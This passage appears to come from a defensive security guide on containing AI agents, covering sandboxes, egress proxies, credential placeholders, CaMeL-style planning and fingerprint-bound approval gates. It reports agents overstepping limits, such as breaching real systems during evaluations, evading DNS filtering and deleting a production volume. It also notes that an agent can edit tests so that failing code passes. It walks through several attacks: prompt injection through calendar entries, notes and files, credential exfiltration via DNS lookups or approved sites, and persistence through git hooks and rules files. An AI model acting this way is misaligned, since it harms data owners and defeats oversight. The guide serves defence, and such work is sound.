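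A better arrangement is to let the agent run code freely inside a sandbox and require approval for promotion, which means moving code or its results out of the sandbox into a system that people rely on. The 300 test runs then need no approval, and the reviewer examines one finished change. Lilly Tech Systems, a training site, advises against letting agents change servers and networks directly. In the common version of this arrangement that it describes, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared code. An automated pipeline works out what the changes would do, waits for a person's approval and then applies them.

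The approval gate works only if nothing important can leave the sandbox by another route. A script that sends customer records to an outside server does its damage during a test run, before anyone has proposed promoting it. Letting an agent run code without approval is therefore safe only in a sandbox that holds no valuable credentials and tightly restricts outbound traffic.

Promotion covers results as well as code. An agent might write a script in the sandbox that calculates next month's room prices. The script affects nothing outside the sandbox, and the company may delete it afterwards, but an error in the prices could cost a great deal once they are on the website. Here a reviewer would learn more from comparing the new prices with the current ones than from reading the script.

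Teams should also move only the approved source files out of the sandbox and rebuild the software from them on a clean machine. Copying the whole sandbox into production may bring along altered libraries or leftover programs that nobody reviewed. The clean machine should run tests that the agent cannot edit, because an agent that can change both the code and the tests can make a failing program pass.

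A single review at the end can still be difficult. A person who would have ignored 300 prompts may also skim 3,000 changed lines. Asking the agent for several small pull requests, each with its own preview, makes review easier but brings back some interruptions.

### When writing a file amounts to running it

Some files run without anyone deciding to run them. Git can run scripts called hooks whenever a developer saves a new version of the code, and a package manager may run a package's setup script during installation. The pipeline that Lilly Tech Systems describes starts automatically when someone opens a pull request that changes certain files. If the agent can also edit the pipeline's instructions, the edited version may run before a reviewer has read it, possibly with the pipeline's credentials.

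Writing these files triggers execution, so a gate between the two steps comes too late. The team has to require approval for writing them or make them read-only for the agent. The same applies to configuration files that do not look like code. NHI Mgmt Group, an industry site on managing the credentials of software and machines, argues that a generated file needs the same controls as code if an interpreter or infrastructure tool will later read it.

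Code can leave the sandbox through a shared folder without passing through the promotion gate, and this is easy to miss. Suppose a sandbox shares a project folder with the developer's laptop. If the agent writes a Git hook in that folder, the hook may run on the laptop with the developer's full permissions the next time the developer commits. To find such gaps, the team can check which program next reads each location the agent can write to, and with whose permissions.

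Rules files belong on the list too, even though they don't run as code, because they shape the code that agents write later, as Pillar Security demonstrated. An agent that can edit its own rules file can carry an attacker's instruction from one task into the next.

### Writing the plan before reading untrusted data

The controls described so far are designed for cases where an attacker may already have influenced the code. Some researchers have tried to prevent that influence by having the model write its program before it reads any untrusted content.

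In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

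In the "code-then-execute" pattern, the agent turns the user's request into a short program, and ordinary software runs the program on the untrusted data. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has a language model format the entries and emails the result to the boss's address. The model that formats the entries cannot call any tools. If an attacker has planted a calendar entry with an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the inbox is not forwarded, because the program contains no step that reads it.

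Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can still change what the email says. They also acknowledge that the pattern does not protect against planted text in the request itself, which a user might unknowingly paste from a website.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, follows this pattern and adds controls on the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

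1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, makes each tool call.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This "quarantined" model cannot use tools, and the planning model never receives its output as instructions.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and a list of who may read it.
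5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tagged values and allows or refuses the call.

The tags matter when untrusted data determines where something goes. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a contract to the client named in meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could insert their own address. The program would run as planned and send the contract to the attacker. With CaMeL, the user's company could write a policy that blocks sending contracts to any address that came from the notes rather than from the company's contact list.

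*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical basis for this kind of protection. In its formal model, changes to data labelled untrusted cannot affect any value that counts as trusted. No filter for suspicious text can offer this guarantee, which holds even if the language model is easy to fool.

But this protection depends on what the tags track. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that secrets can leak if the tags follow data but ignore the choices a program makes. For example, a program might send "yes" if a private note contains a certain word and "no" if it doesn't. Neither message contains any text from the note, so both could pass a check on their contents, but anyone who sees which message arrived learns whether the note contains that word.

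These restrictions also reduce the number of tasks an agent can finish. Researchers often measure this on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks that include injection attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, calls the reduction CaMeL causes on AgentDojo "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

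Other measurements suggest that the loss in completed tasks depends heavily on the setup. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with five models. In almost every pairing of a defence with a model, fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded. Without a defence, the benchmark's standard attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. When there was no attack, agents with these defences completed between 26.3% and 66.7% of tasks, depending on the pairing, while undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2%. A company considering either defence should therefore measure the loss on its own tasks and model.

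CaMeL also takes work to install, because somebody has to write policies for each application and every action has to go through CaMeL's interpreter. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because the test setup could not accommodate the policies and interpreter without replacing the core of the defence.

Planning first protects against planted text but not against a planner that misunderstands the request. If the user asks for a clean-up and the planning model writes a program that deletes too much, the program will still run as written. A person could review the program before it runs, and *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version in which software checks the whole plan against security policies before any step begins. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracing where each value came from could make human confirmation more efficient. In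 the contract example, a reviewer would learn that the address came from the meeting notes, which is more useful than seeing the address alone.

Coding agents fit these designs poorly because they usually can't plan the whole task in advance. An agent has to read an error message before it can decide what to change, and the message may contain text from an untrusted library. In their ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply code-then-execute to an email and calendar assistant and to a booking assistant, but not to the software engineering agent. A company could reasonably use these designs for assistants with predictable tasks, but its coding agents will still need a sandbox and a gate at promotion.

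## Running code in a sandbox and controlling its network access

Coding agents need a sandbox, but Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that the sandbox works only together with egress controls, which restrict outbound network traffic. With unrestricted network access, code can send out any password the sandbox lets it read. Code that can write anywhere can also get around egress controls by altering a startup file, which later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

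The operating system, not the harness, has to enforce these limits. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a command before it starts, but cannot monitor or control the programs the command launches. Operating system restrictions cover every program in the sandbox, however it started.

### Four kinds of sandbox

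Sandboxes differ mainly in how directly the code inside can reach the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Programs open files and network connections through requests to the kernel called system calls. A flaw in the kernel can let a malicious program take over the whole machine.

The lightest option is to have the operating system restrict ordinary programs. With Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, the harness starts a command with a list of the files and connections it may use, and the operating system blocks everything else. This requires no separate environment, and Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the overhead as very low. But the command still runs on the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let it escape. Anthropic regards this kind of sandbox as a significant improvement for many single developers and automated build systems.

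A container gives code its own view of the files, processes and network, but shares the host's kernel. It adds little overhead, and how well it isolates the code depends on its settings. Anthropic's example of a hardened container has no network access, a read-only file system, an ordinary user account, and limits on memory and the number of processes. One careless setting can undo these protections. For example, code that can reach the control socket of the container software Docker can in effect control the host. A container is enough when a team wants a repeatable environment and doesn't expect the code to attack the kernel.

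A user-space kernel such as gVisor adds a layer between the container and the host. gVisor handles most system calls itself, so hostile code has to break gVisor first and even then has limited access to the real kernel. The slowdown depends on the workload. Pure calculation runs at about full speed, but Anthropic says that code which constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's agents, reports much smaller overheads of 20 to 40% for reading files in sequence and 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection, compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to reply. The two accounts are compatible because the workloads differ. Installing a package with thousands of small files is probably closer to Anthropic's slow case, so a team should time its own builds.

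A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. The code still shares the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Starting a new microVM for each of an agent's 300 test runs would add less than 40 seconds in total.

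| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Running cost | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | The kernel | Very low | One developer working on fairly trusted code |
| Container | The kernel | Low | Repeatable builds, with hardened settings |
| User-space kernel | The kernel, but mostly out of reach | Near zero for calculation, high for heavy file use | Untrusted content, or several customers on one machine |
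| MicroVM | The hardware and hypervisor | A separate kernel to start and maintain | Code that may be hostile |

Start-up time matters more for very short tasks. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are disproportionate for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. It proposes using operating-system restrictions instead, with a target start-up time of under 10 milliseconds.

### Choosing a sandbox

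NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine wherever possible, because agents run arbitrary code by design and that code can attack a shared kernel. It considers gVisor better than fully sharing the kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) presents a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, on the grounds that this is the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough. Anthropic, however, says virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, since their safety depends on the hypervisor and on the software that emulates hardware devices. A team that already runs gVisor well probably has more urgent problems than replacing it.

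The choice also depends on who will answer the approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code uses operating-system restrictions because most of its users are developers who can read a shell command and judge the risk. Users of Cowork, Anthropic's product for general office work, usually cannot, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a boundary that does not rely on their judgement.

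Strong isolation can also make everyday work harder. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes on 23 tasks a developer might give a coding agent. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel's own developers made the comparison, and they caution that the products have different purposes.

These failures affect security because people respond by making exceptions. Docker commands do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic provides a setting that runs chosen commands outside it, with the user's full access. If an exempt command runs a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it outside the sandbox. A slightly weaker sandbox with no exceptions may protect a team better than a strong one that developers keep bypassing.

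Isolation can also hide the agent's activity from a company's security staff. Many companies run software on each computer to detect suspicious behaviour, but Anthropic's customers found that this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

Any type of sandbox becomes more dangerous the longer it is used. NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes accumulate credentials and code from earlier projects, which an attacker who takes over the agent can use. It advises creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding a virtual machine on a schedule, such as weekly.

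### Keeping secrets outside

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions, but it included a step to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts.

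Because the user had given the instruction, a program checking whether the agent was following the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by hiding the file from Claude and blocking the outgoing request.

Hiding the file creates a practical problem, because the agent may need a credential to do its job. The usual solution is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on the agent's requests:

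1. The agent sends a request with no credential, or with a meaningless placeholder.
2. The proxy checks that its rules permit the destination.
3. The proxy adds the real credential and forwards the request.
4. The service replies, and the proxy passes the reply to the agent.

Claude Code can give sandboxed code placeholders instead of real credentials. For each credential, the user lists the hosts that may receive the real value, and a proxy substitutes it in requests to those hosts. The proxy needs to decrypt requests to do this. If it can't, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the credential isn't exposed.

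A proxy can check a request as well as supply the credential for it. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent's copy of Git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy confirms, among other things, that the agent is pushing code only to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

Those checks matter because keeping a credential secret does not stop an agent from misusing it. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a proxy that checked only each request's destination, the agent could not have read the token, but the proxy would still have attached it to the deletion request.

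Project folders often contain secrets, such as database passwords in a file called `.env`. Making the folder read-only does not protect them, because reading the file is enough to steal them. Anthropic suggests copying only the necessary source files into the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends starting with few or no credentials, then adding the ones the task requires, preferably as short-lived tokens.

### Egress control, step by step

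The six agencies' guidance calls for a person to approve network egress beforehand. Network rules make this workable by allowing or blocking most connections in advance. A team can build the rules in five steps.

A sandbox should start by blocking every network connection. If connections are allowed by default, the team has to predict every dangerous destination, and an attacker can register a new one in minutes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on company servers. The design blocks traffic in both directions and then adds exceptions, though its sandboxes for running code typically get no outside access.

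The sandbox should then have one way out, through the proxy. Configuring programs to use the proxy is not enough, because some ignore the setting. In the test environment of *Permission Denied* (2026), a firewall rule rejects any traffic from the agent, or from programs its commands start, that bypasses the proxy. Requiring all traffic to use the proxy breaks some legitimate tools. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers cannot connect even to a permitted host, because they don't support the proxy.

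Next, the team lists the destinations that the agent may contact. It should list them by domain name, because the IP addresses of outside services change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* allows an agent to reach name lookup, the gateway to its tools and usually just one outside service, the model. *Permission Denied* uses a fixed list of 205 domains for software developers. A list that long prevents many interruptions, but an attacker may be able to receive data through any of those domains. To find out which connections agents need, a team can use an audit mode like the one in *Avalon-M1* (2026), which logs the connections that a rule would block but lets them through. The agent should handle nothing sensitive during that trial.

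The fourth step is to restrict name lookups. Before connecting to a website, a program looks up its numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS), and the lookup may reach a server that the domain's owner controls. Code can therefore leak a password by looking up an invented name such as `mypassword.attacker.example`, without connecting to any website. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted DNS servers. This prevents the leak only if those servers refuse unapproved names, since a server that forwards every lookup would deliver the password. It is simpler to block lookups inside the sandbox and have the proxy look up a name after checking it against the allowlist.

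The proxy should also check the address that a domain name resolves to, because an attacker can point an innocent-looking name at a machine inside the company's network. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, including the one where cloud servers get information about themselves. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar check. *Agent approvals & security* warns that the check reduces the risk without eliminating it, and advises anyone who expects hostile DNS servers to add controls at a lower level of the network.

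Finally, the team limits what the agent may send. Most web traffic is encrypted, and by default Claude Code's proxy reads only the name of the host a program requests. A program may be able to exploit this through domain fronting, which means naming a permitted host outside the encrypted connection and a different one inside it. A proxy that decrypts each request can detect the mismatch. It can also apply rules to the path (the part of the address after the host name) and to the method, which indicates whether a request is meant to fetch or submit data.

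*Avalon-M1* describes a proxy of this kind, which its developers use while training a model. It can distinguish downloading a package from uploading one to the same site. It can also give a sandbox broad network access during setup and narrower access once the agent starts. The proxy closes every existing connection before the new rules take effect, so a program cannot keep one open to use later.

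To decrypt traffic, the team has to install a certificate in each sandbox so that programs trust the proxy, and some programs will still fail to connect. The proxy can also read all traffic passing through it, including passwords, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. Even with decryption, the address of a download can contain a secret, so rules that permit only downloads work best for sites whose request logs an attacker cannot read.

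### How an approved site can receive stolen data

Anthropic learned from an outside report that Cowork could be made to send a user's files to an attacker through an approved site. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist included their address. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's project folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them using the attacker's key. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was approved, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

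The virtual machine had worked as designed. The mistake was treating the allowlist as a list of safe sites. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as granting a capability, because it lets the agent use every function the site offers, including sending files to anyone with an account there.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which rejects any request to Anthropic's servers that doesn't carry the session token issued to that machine. The check has to happen there because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those sent by any other customer's program.

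Many useful sites let anyone open an account, so permission to contact `github.com`, for example, may let an agent push private code to a stranger's repository. A decrypting proxy could restrict the agent to URLs under the company's own account. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests a similar restriction on which accounts an agent may contact through messaging services, where the server's address is the same whether the agent is writing to a colleague or an attacker.

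Before approving a site, a team should ask what a stranger with an account there could receive. The answer is probably nothing if the site only publishes documentation, but it could be the company's entire codebase if the site offers cloud storage or code hosting.

### What remains for a person to approve

Most commands in a well-configured sandbox can damage only a working copy, so a reviewer sees only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, such as promoting changes out of the working copy, writing outside the project folder or contacting an unfamiliar site.

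Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic does not give the number of users or sessions behind the figure, and the reduction may be smaller at companies whose work needs more outside access. The figure also measures interruptions, not safety, so it does not show whether people reviewed the remaining prompts more carefully.

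Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents have different defaults. The table covers agents running on a developer's own computer, based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's from June 2026.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
| Where can sandboxed commands write? | The project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders |
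| What can they contact? | No domains at first, with a prompt for each new one | Nothing, with a prompt for commands that need the network |
| What if a command needs to run outside the sandbox? | The user gets a prompt in the standard mode | The user gets a prompt |

With its sandbox off, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. With the sandbox on, commands can still read nearly all files on the computer, including those that contain credentials, unless the user blocks them. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and outside tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol have the user's full access if they run on the same machine.

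Codex's network filter is a separate setting that is off by default, so a developer who turns on network access but not the filter gives every command unrestricted internet access. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has stricter defaults. It downloads the software a task needs during setup, then removes any stored secrets and disconnects the network before the agent starts.

OpenAI (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for its own staff. Administrators require the sandbox, allow expected destinations and block certain others, including Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Unfamiliar domains need approval, and an automated reviewer handles some of these requests instead of a person.

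### Whether to remember an approval

When a person approves an action that crosses the boundary, the harness can apply that decision once or keep it for later actions. In Claude Code, answering "Yes" to a request for a new host allows that host for the rest of the session, and another option saves the permission for future sessions. OpenAI lets its staff approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

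NVIDIA recommends requiring approval each time an agent takes an action that breaks isolation, and states that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." In its example, a developer lets an agent edit a shell startup file for a good reason. If the harness remembers the approval, an attacker who later redirects the agent can plant code in the same file without triggering another approval prompt.

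Asking every time can lead to approval fatigue, as NVIDIA acknowledges. Suppose an agent contacts an unlisted documentation site 40 times in a session. If each approval takes 30 seconds, approving every request would take 20 minutes, and the reviewer would probably stop reading the requests well before the fortieth. Remembering the first approval reduces this to 30 seconds, but nobody reviews the other 39 requests. If the site accepts uploads, one of those requests could contain the company's source code.

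NVIDIA also recommends allowlists, which are standing permissions too, so the disagreement is over how permission is granted. A team can review an allowlist entry without rushing, limit it to downloads and remove it later, whereas a developer who clicks "don't ask again" mid-task is usually thinking about the task and may not realise how much the click permits. In Claude Code, for example, a saved rule that allows every `curl` command also lets the agent rerun such a command outside the sandbox without asking.

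As a compromise, Claude Code's auto mode has the agent list the hosts each command needs. Approval opens those hosts to that command only, until it finishes, so a software installation can make hundreds of connections with one approval.

A sensible policy would remember an approval only if its worst later use would be tolerable, as with reading a public site that accepts no uploads. Uploads and changes outside the project folder should need approval each time. If the same request keeps appearing, the team should consider adding a narrow rule to the allowlist. Some actions should be blocked without a prompt. NVIDIA recommends that a company block access to its most sensitive files in a way that no individual's approval can override, and that only people edit the agent's configuration files.

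### Three steps of one task

Suppose the hotel booking company asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent's code runs in a microVM, and a decrypting proxy permits downloads from the package registry and one documentation site. The agent installs a package already listed in the project's requirements, reads its documentation, and then tries to upload the test log to a log-sharing site that nobody at the company has used.

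| Step | What the sandbox does | What the proxy does | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the declared package | Confines the package's setup script | Permits the download | The harness, by a rule for declared packages |
| Read the documentation | Keeps the project's secrets out of reach | Permits a download from a listed site | The proxy, by its allowlist |
| Upload the log | Lets the agent read the log, which is in the project folder | Holds the request because the site is not listed | A person |

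The harness has to decide about the package because the proxy can't distinguish a declared package from any other on the same registry. Anthropic's auto mode also makes this distinction, with an exception for packages already declared in the project. If the agent had chosen a new package, perhaps one an attacker had given a name copied from a popular library, the company's rule would have sent the request to a person. A declared package may still be unsafe, so its setup script runs in the sandbox.

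Reading the documentation needs no approval, but the page could contain planted instructions, and the proxy does not check page content. The agent might follow an instruction to upload the log "for diagnosis". It might also upload the log to get help, without any attack. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent tried to share a script for debugging through GitHub's Gist service.

The reviewer therefore sees one prompt for the whole task, for the only step that could send company data to a stranger. The prompt should show the destination and the contents of the log. If the log contains guests' names and email addresses, the reviewer should refuse, and the agent can continue working with the log inside the sandbox. If nobody answers, the proxy should keep the request blocked.

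### Checking that the isolation works

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' real systems during security evaluations. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, attributes this to a misconfigured test. In September, the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's disclosure that an agent in a training run had got past its DNS filtering. Both companies employ specialists in containing agents, so other teams should not assume their own settings work as intended.

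A sandbox can also be missing without anyone noticing. If a required component isn't installed, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, though an administrator can make it refuse to start. A team can test the sandbox by having the agent try to create a file outside the permitted folders, look up an invented domain name, and contact an unlisted site both through the proxy and directly. Every attempt should fail, and the team should repeat the test after each change to the settings.

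Code can also run before protections take effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted a project. In the most direct case, a developer opened a repository to review it, and Claude Code ran a command from a settings file that an attacker had put there. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

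Teams should test the parts they build themselves more thoroughly than the standard tools. Anthropic says that gVisor and the hypervisor have been reliable across its products, while the custom proxy let files out of Cowork. Attackers have been probing the standard tools for years, but they may never have seriously tried to get around a company's own proxy rules.

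## Building the approval step

Even with a good sandbox and network rules, a person has to decide about some requests, such as promoting code, uploading a file to an unfamiliar site or sending money. The approval software has to hold the action while the person decides, show what the action will do, and make sure it runs only the action the person approved.

Suppose the hotel booking company also has an agent that answers guests' emails and prepares refunds. A guest cancels a group booking for a wedding, and the company owes her $4,800, far more than the agent may refund without approval.

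### From proposal to record

The refund passes through six states:

| State | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent emits a tool call to pay $4,800 into the guest's bank account |
| Held | The gate saves the call and tells the agent that it is waiting for approval |
| Shown | A finance manager opens the request on a page the agent cannot reach |
| Approved, refused or expired | The manager decides, or the deadline passes |
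| Executed | The gate checks the approval again and sends the payment |
| Recorded | The gate stores the payment service's reply with the approval |

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a gate that saves the whole call, including its parameters and the records they refer to, and later resumes from that copy. The agent receives a reference number and an estimated wait, so it can answer other guests in the meantime. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on to the user.

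An agent may also write a script that issues the refund as one of many steps. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans generated code for calls to sensitive tools and pauses before running it. A scan could miss a call that the code assembles only as it runs, so the refund tool itself should also require approval.

"Approved" and "executed" need to be separate states because a payment can fail after somebody approves it. It can also succeed without the gate receiving confirmation, if the network loses the payment service's reply. Retrying could then pay the guest twice, as *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's system, EffectMatch, marks an approval as used before it sends the request, so a crash cannot make the approval valid again. It also stops any work that depends on the payment while the outcome is unknown.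 Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets them recognise and ignore a repeated request. Without one, a person should check whether the payment went through before anyone tries again.

### When nobody answers

If the manager does not respond, the gate must treat the request as refused. If it instead approved unanswered requests after an hour, it would approve everything over a public holiday or whenever the notification system broke, and an attacker could time a request for three in the morning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that systems fail safe by default, with agents stopping and escalating to a person when the situation is uncertain. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* includes an option for automatic approval, which a team should not use for irreversible actions.

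Refusing by default makes the guest wait longer for her money. That delay usually does much less harm than paying the wrong person, but for a few actions the delay is the greater danger. During an attack, for example, a company may need to disconnect a server within minutes. The team should identify such actions beforehand and let the agent take a reversible version without approval, such as disconnecting the server but not erasing it. A timeout doesn't separate these actions from the rest, because it treats all unanswered requests alike.

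An agent that works overnight should finish whatever doesn't depend on the refund, save its work and stop. The run should end with the status "waiting for approval", not "success", and include a list of the held requests. The harness should also revoke any temporary credentials so that they don't stay active while nobody is watching. If the request has expired by morning, the agent can propose the refund again using current data.

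The gate needs one deadline for the manager's answer and another for using the approval. The company might give the manager until the end of the next working day to decide, but make the approval expire 15 minutes after she gives it.

A requester should not be able to resubmit a refused request immediately in slightly different words. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a gateway that shows one pending request per session, merges identical retries and locks the requester out after three refusals.

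### What the reviewer sees

The manager needs to know what will happen, to whom, what else will change, whether anyone can undo it, and whether somebody asked for it. The gate can collect nearly all of this without relying on the agent:

| Question | What the manager sees | Where the gate gets it |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | A bank transfer of $4,800.00 | The saved call |
| Who receives it? | The account ending 4417, which paid for the booking | The saved call and the payment records |
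| What else changes? | Booking 20718 closes and the guest receives an email | A dry run of the refund tool |
| Can the company undo it? | Not unless the recipient returns the money | The team's inventory of actions |
| Did anyone ask for it? | The guest's cancellation email, in full | The mail system |
| Why does the agent propose it? | The agent's explanation, marked as unchecked | The agent |

The agent's explanation comes last because an agent that has misunderstood its task will repeat the mistake in its explanation. At PocketOS, software could have looked up the volume's identifier at Railway and shown a reviewer that the volume held the production database, even if the agent's explanation was wrong.

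Kodathala and colleagues build their approval card from the call. The title names every recipient, a warning marks any recipient the user has not dealt with before, and the agent's explanation sits in a closed box labelled untrusted. In tests with simulated reviewers and language models rather than people, these cards generally led to fewer mistaken approvals than descriptions written by the agent.

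Software can't reliably work out whether the user asked for an action, so it should show the reviewer the original request to compare with the action. In the refund example, the request came from a guest, not an employee, so the card should also show whether the sender's address matches the one on the booking. An attacker who has broken into the guest's mailbox would still pass that check.

### Binding the approval to the action

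The action can change between the manager's approval and the payment. To detect this, the gate calculates a fingerprint of the saved call, as the deployment program did for the migration file. It must first put the call into a standard form, because an agent could write the same amount as `4800` or `4800.00`. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues describe writes file paths in full, puts email addresses in lower case and refuses any call with a parameter that the tool doesn't declare.

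Let *H* be the function that produces the fingerprint, *a* the action the manager approved and *b* the action that is about to run, both in standard form. The gate runs *b* only if:

*H*(*b*) = *H*(*a*)

Suppose the company sends payments every ten minutes. Before the approved refund goes out, the agent receives another email that appears to come from the guest and asks for the money to be sent to a new account. The agent changes the payee and resubmits the call with the existing approval. The fingerprints in the table are made up.

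| Field | Approved | Resubmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | 20718 | 20718 |
| Amount | $4,800.00 | $4,800.00 |
| Payee's account | Ending 4417 | Ending 9052 |
| Fingerprint | `7c1e…` | `b93a…` |

The gate blocks the payment because the fingerprints differ, so it doesn't have to judge whether the email is genuine. If it had recorded only "refund for booking 20718 approved", it would have paid the new account. The gate also cancels the original approval, since otherwise the company might send both refunds. The manager then receives a new request, with a warning that the company has never dealt with this account, and can call the guest on the number in the booking. The check takes a few minutes and saves the company $4,800 if the guest hasn't changed banks.

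A fingerprint detects changes only to the data it covers. If the call had named "the guest's account on file" instead of an account number, somebody could have changed the account on file without changing the call. The fingerprints would still have matched, and the money would have gone to the wrong account. The gate should therefore look up the account number before it shows the card and calculates the fingerprint.

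An approval can also become invalid because circumstances change. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves marking an invoice as paid, and then somebody blocks the vendor. The call hasn't changed, but the approval should no longer count. EffectMatch ties each approval to a version of the task's data, so blocking the vendor invalidates the approval. For the refund, the gate could confirm just before paying that the booking is still cancelled, that nobody has already refunded it and that the account is not on a fraud list. A team has to choose these conditions carefully, because a gate that reacted to every database change would cancel most approvals.

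An action can run exactly as approved and still have effects that nobody approved. Zhang and colleagues describe a database that automatically creates a notification whenever someone updates an invoice. Their system, EffectMatch, makes the update inside an open transaction, lists everything that changed and rolls it all back unless the list matches what the application approved. On 206 public business tasks, it let every clean run through and blocked every incorrect change the researchers tested. It can't undo an action that an outside service has already taken, such as a bank transfer. It can only record the mismatch and stop the work that depends on that action.

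### The precedent in European payments

European banks already have to tie approvals to specific payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets the rules for "strong customer authentication", in which a customer proves their identity in at least two ways and the process generates an authentication code. Remote electronic payments also require "dynamic linking", which means the bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, and the bank may accept each code only once.

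The regulation also requires banks to protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering throughout the process. Without that protection, a customer could see one payee while the code authorised a payment to another.

This is a good but incomplete model for agents. Two fields capture most of what matters in a payment, while a database command or shell script may have dozens of details that could cause harm, so an agent's approval gate has to cover every parameter. The precedent also covers only what the code authorises, so a customer who doesn't read the screen can still approve a payment to a thief.

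The EU is replacing the directive that the regulation is based on. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), most of the new provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

### Guarded Commits

Many companies store approvals in a log or a chat thread. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version she approved or what she saw, so the software that carries out the action can't check it. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose storing each approval as a structured record in a ledger, a file to which software can add entries but not change them. A small program called a commit adapter holds the credential for the irreversible action. It acts only if four conditions hold:

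1. The workflow passed through the right kind of approval on the path it actually took. An approval on a different branch of the workflow doesn't count.
2. The reviewer decided under the same version of the company's policy, and the same state of the ledger, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The content about to take effect matches the fingerprint in the approval record.
4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that reuse or rule met its own conditions and produced a new record.

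A reviewer can also edit a proposal instead of accepting or refusing it. If the finance manager deducted a cancellation fee and approved $4,300, the record would hold fingerprints of the original refund, her change and the result. The adapter would accept only the result.

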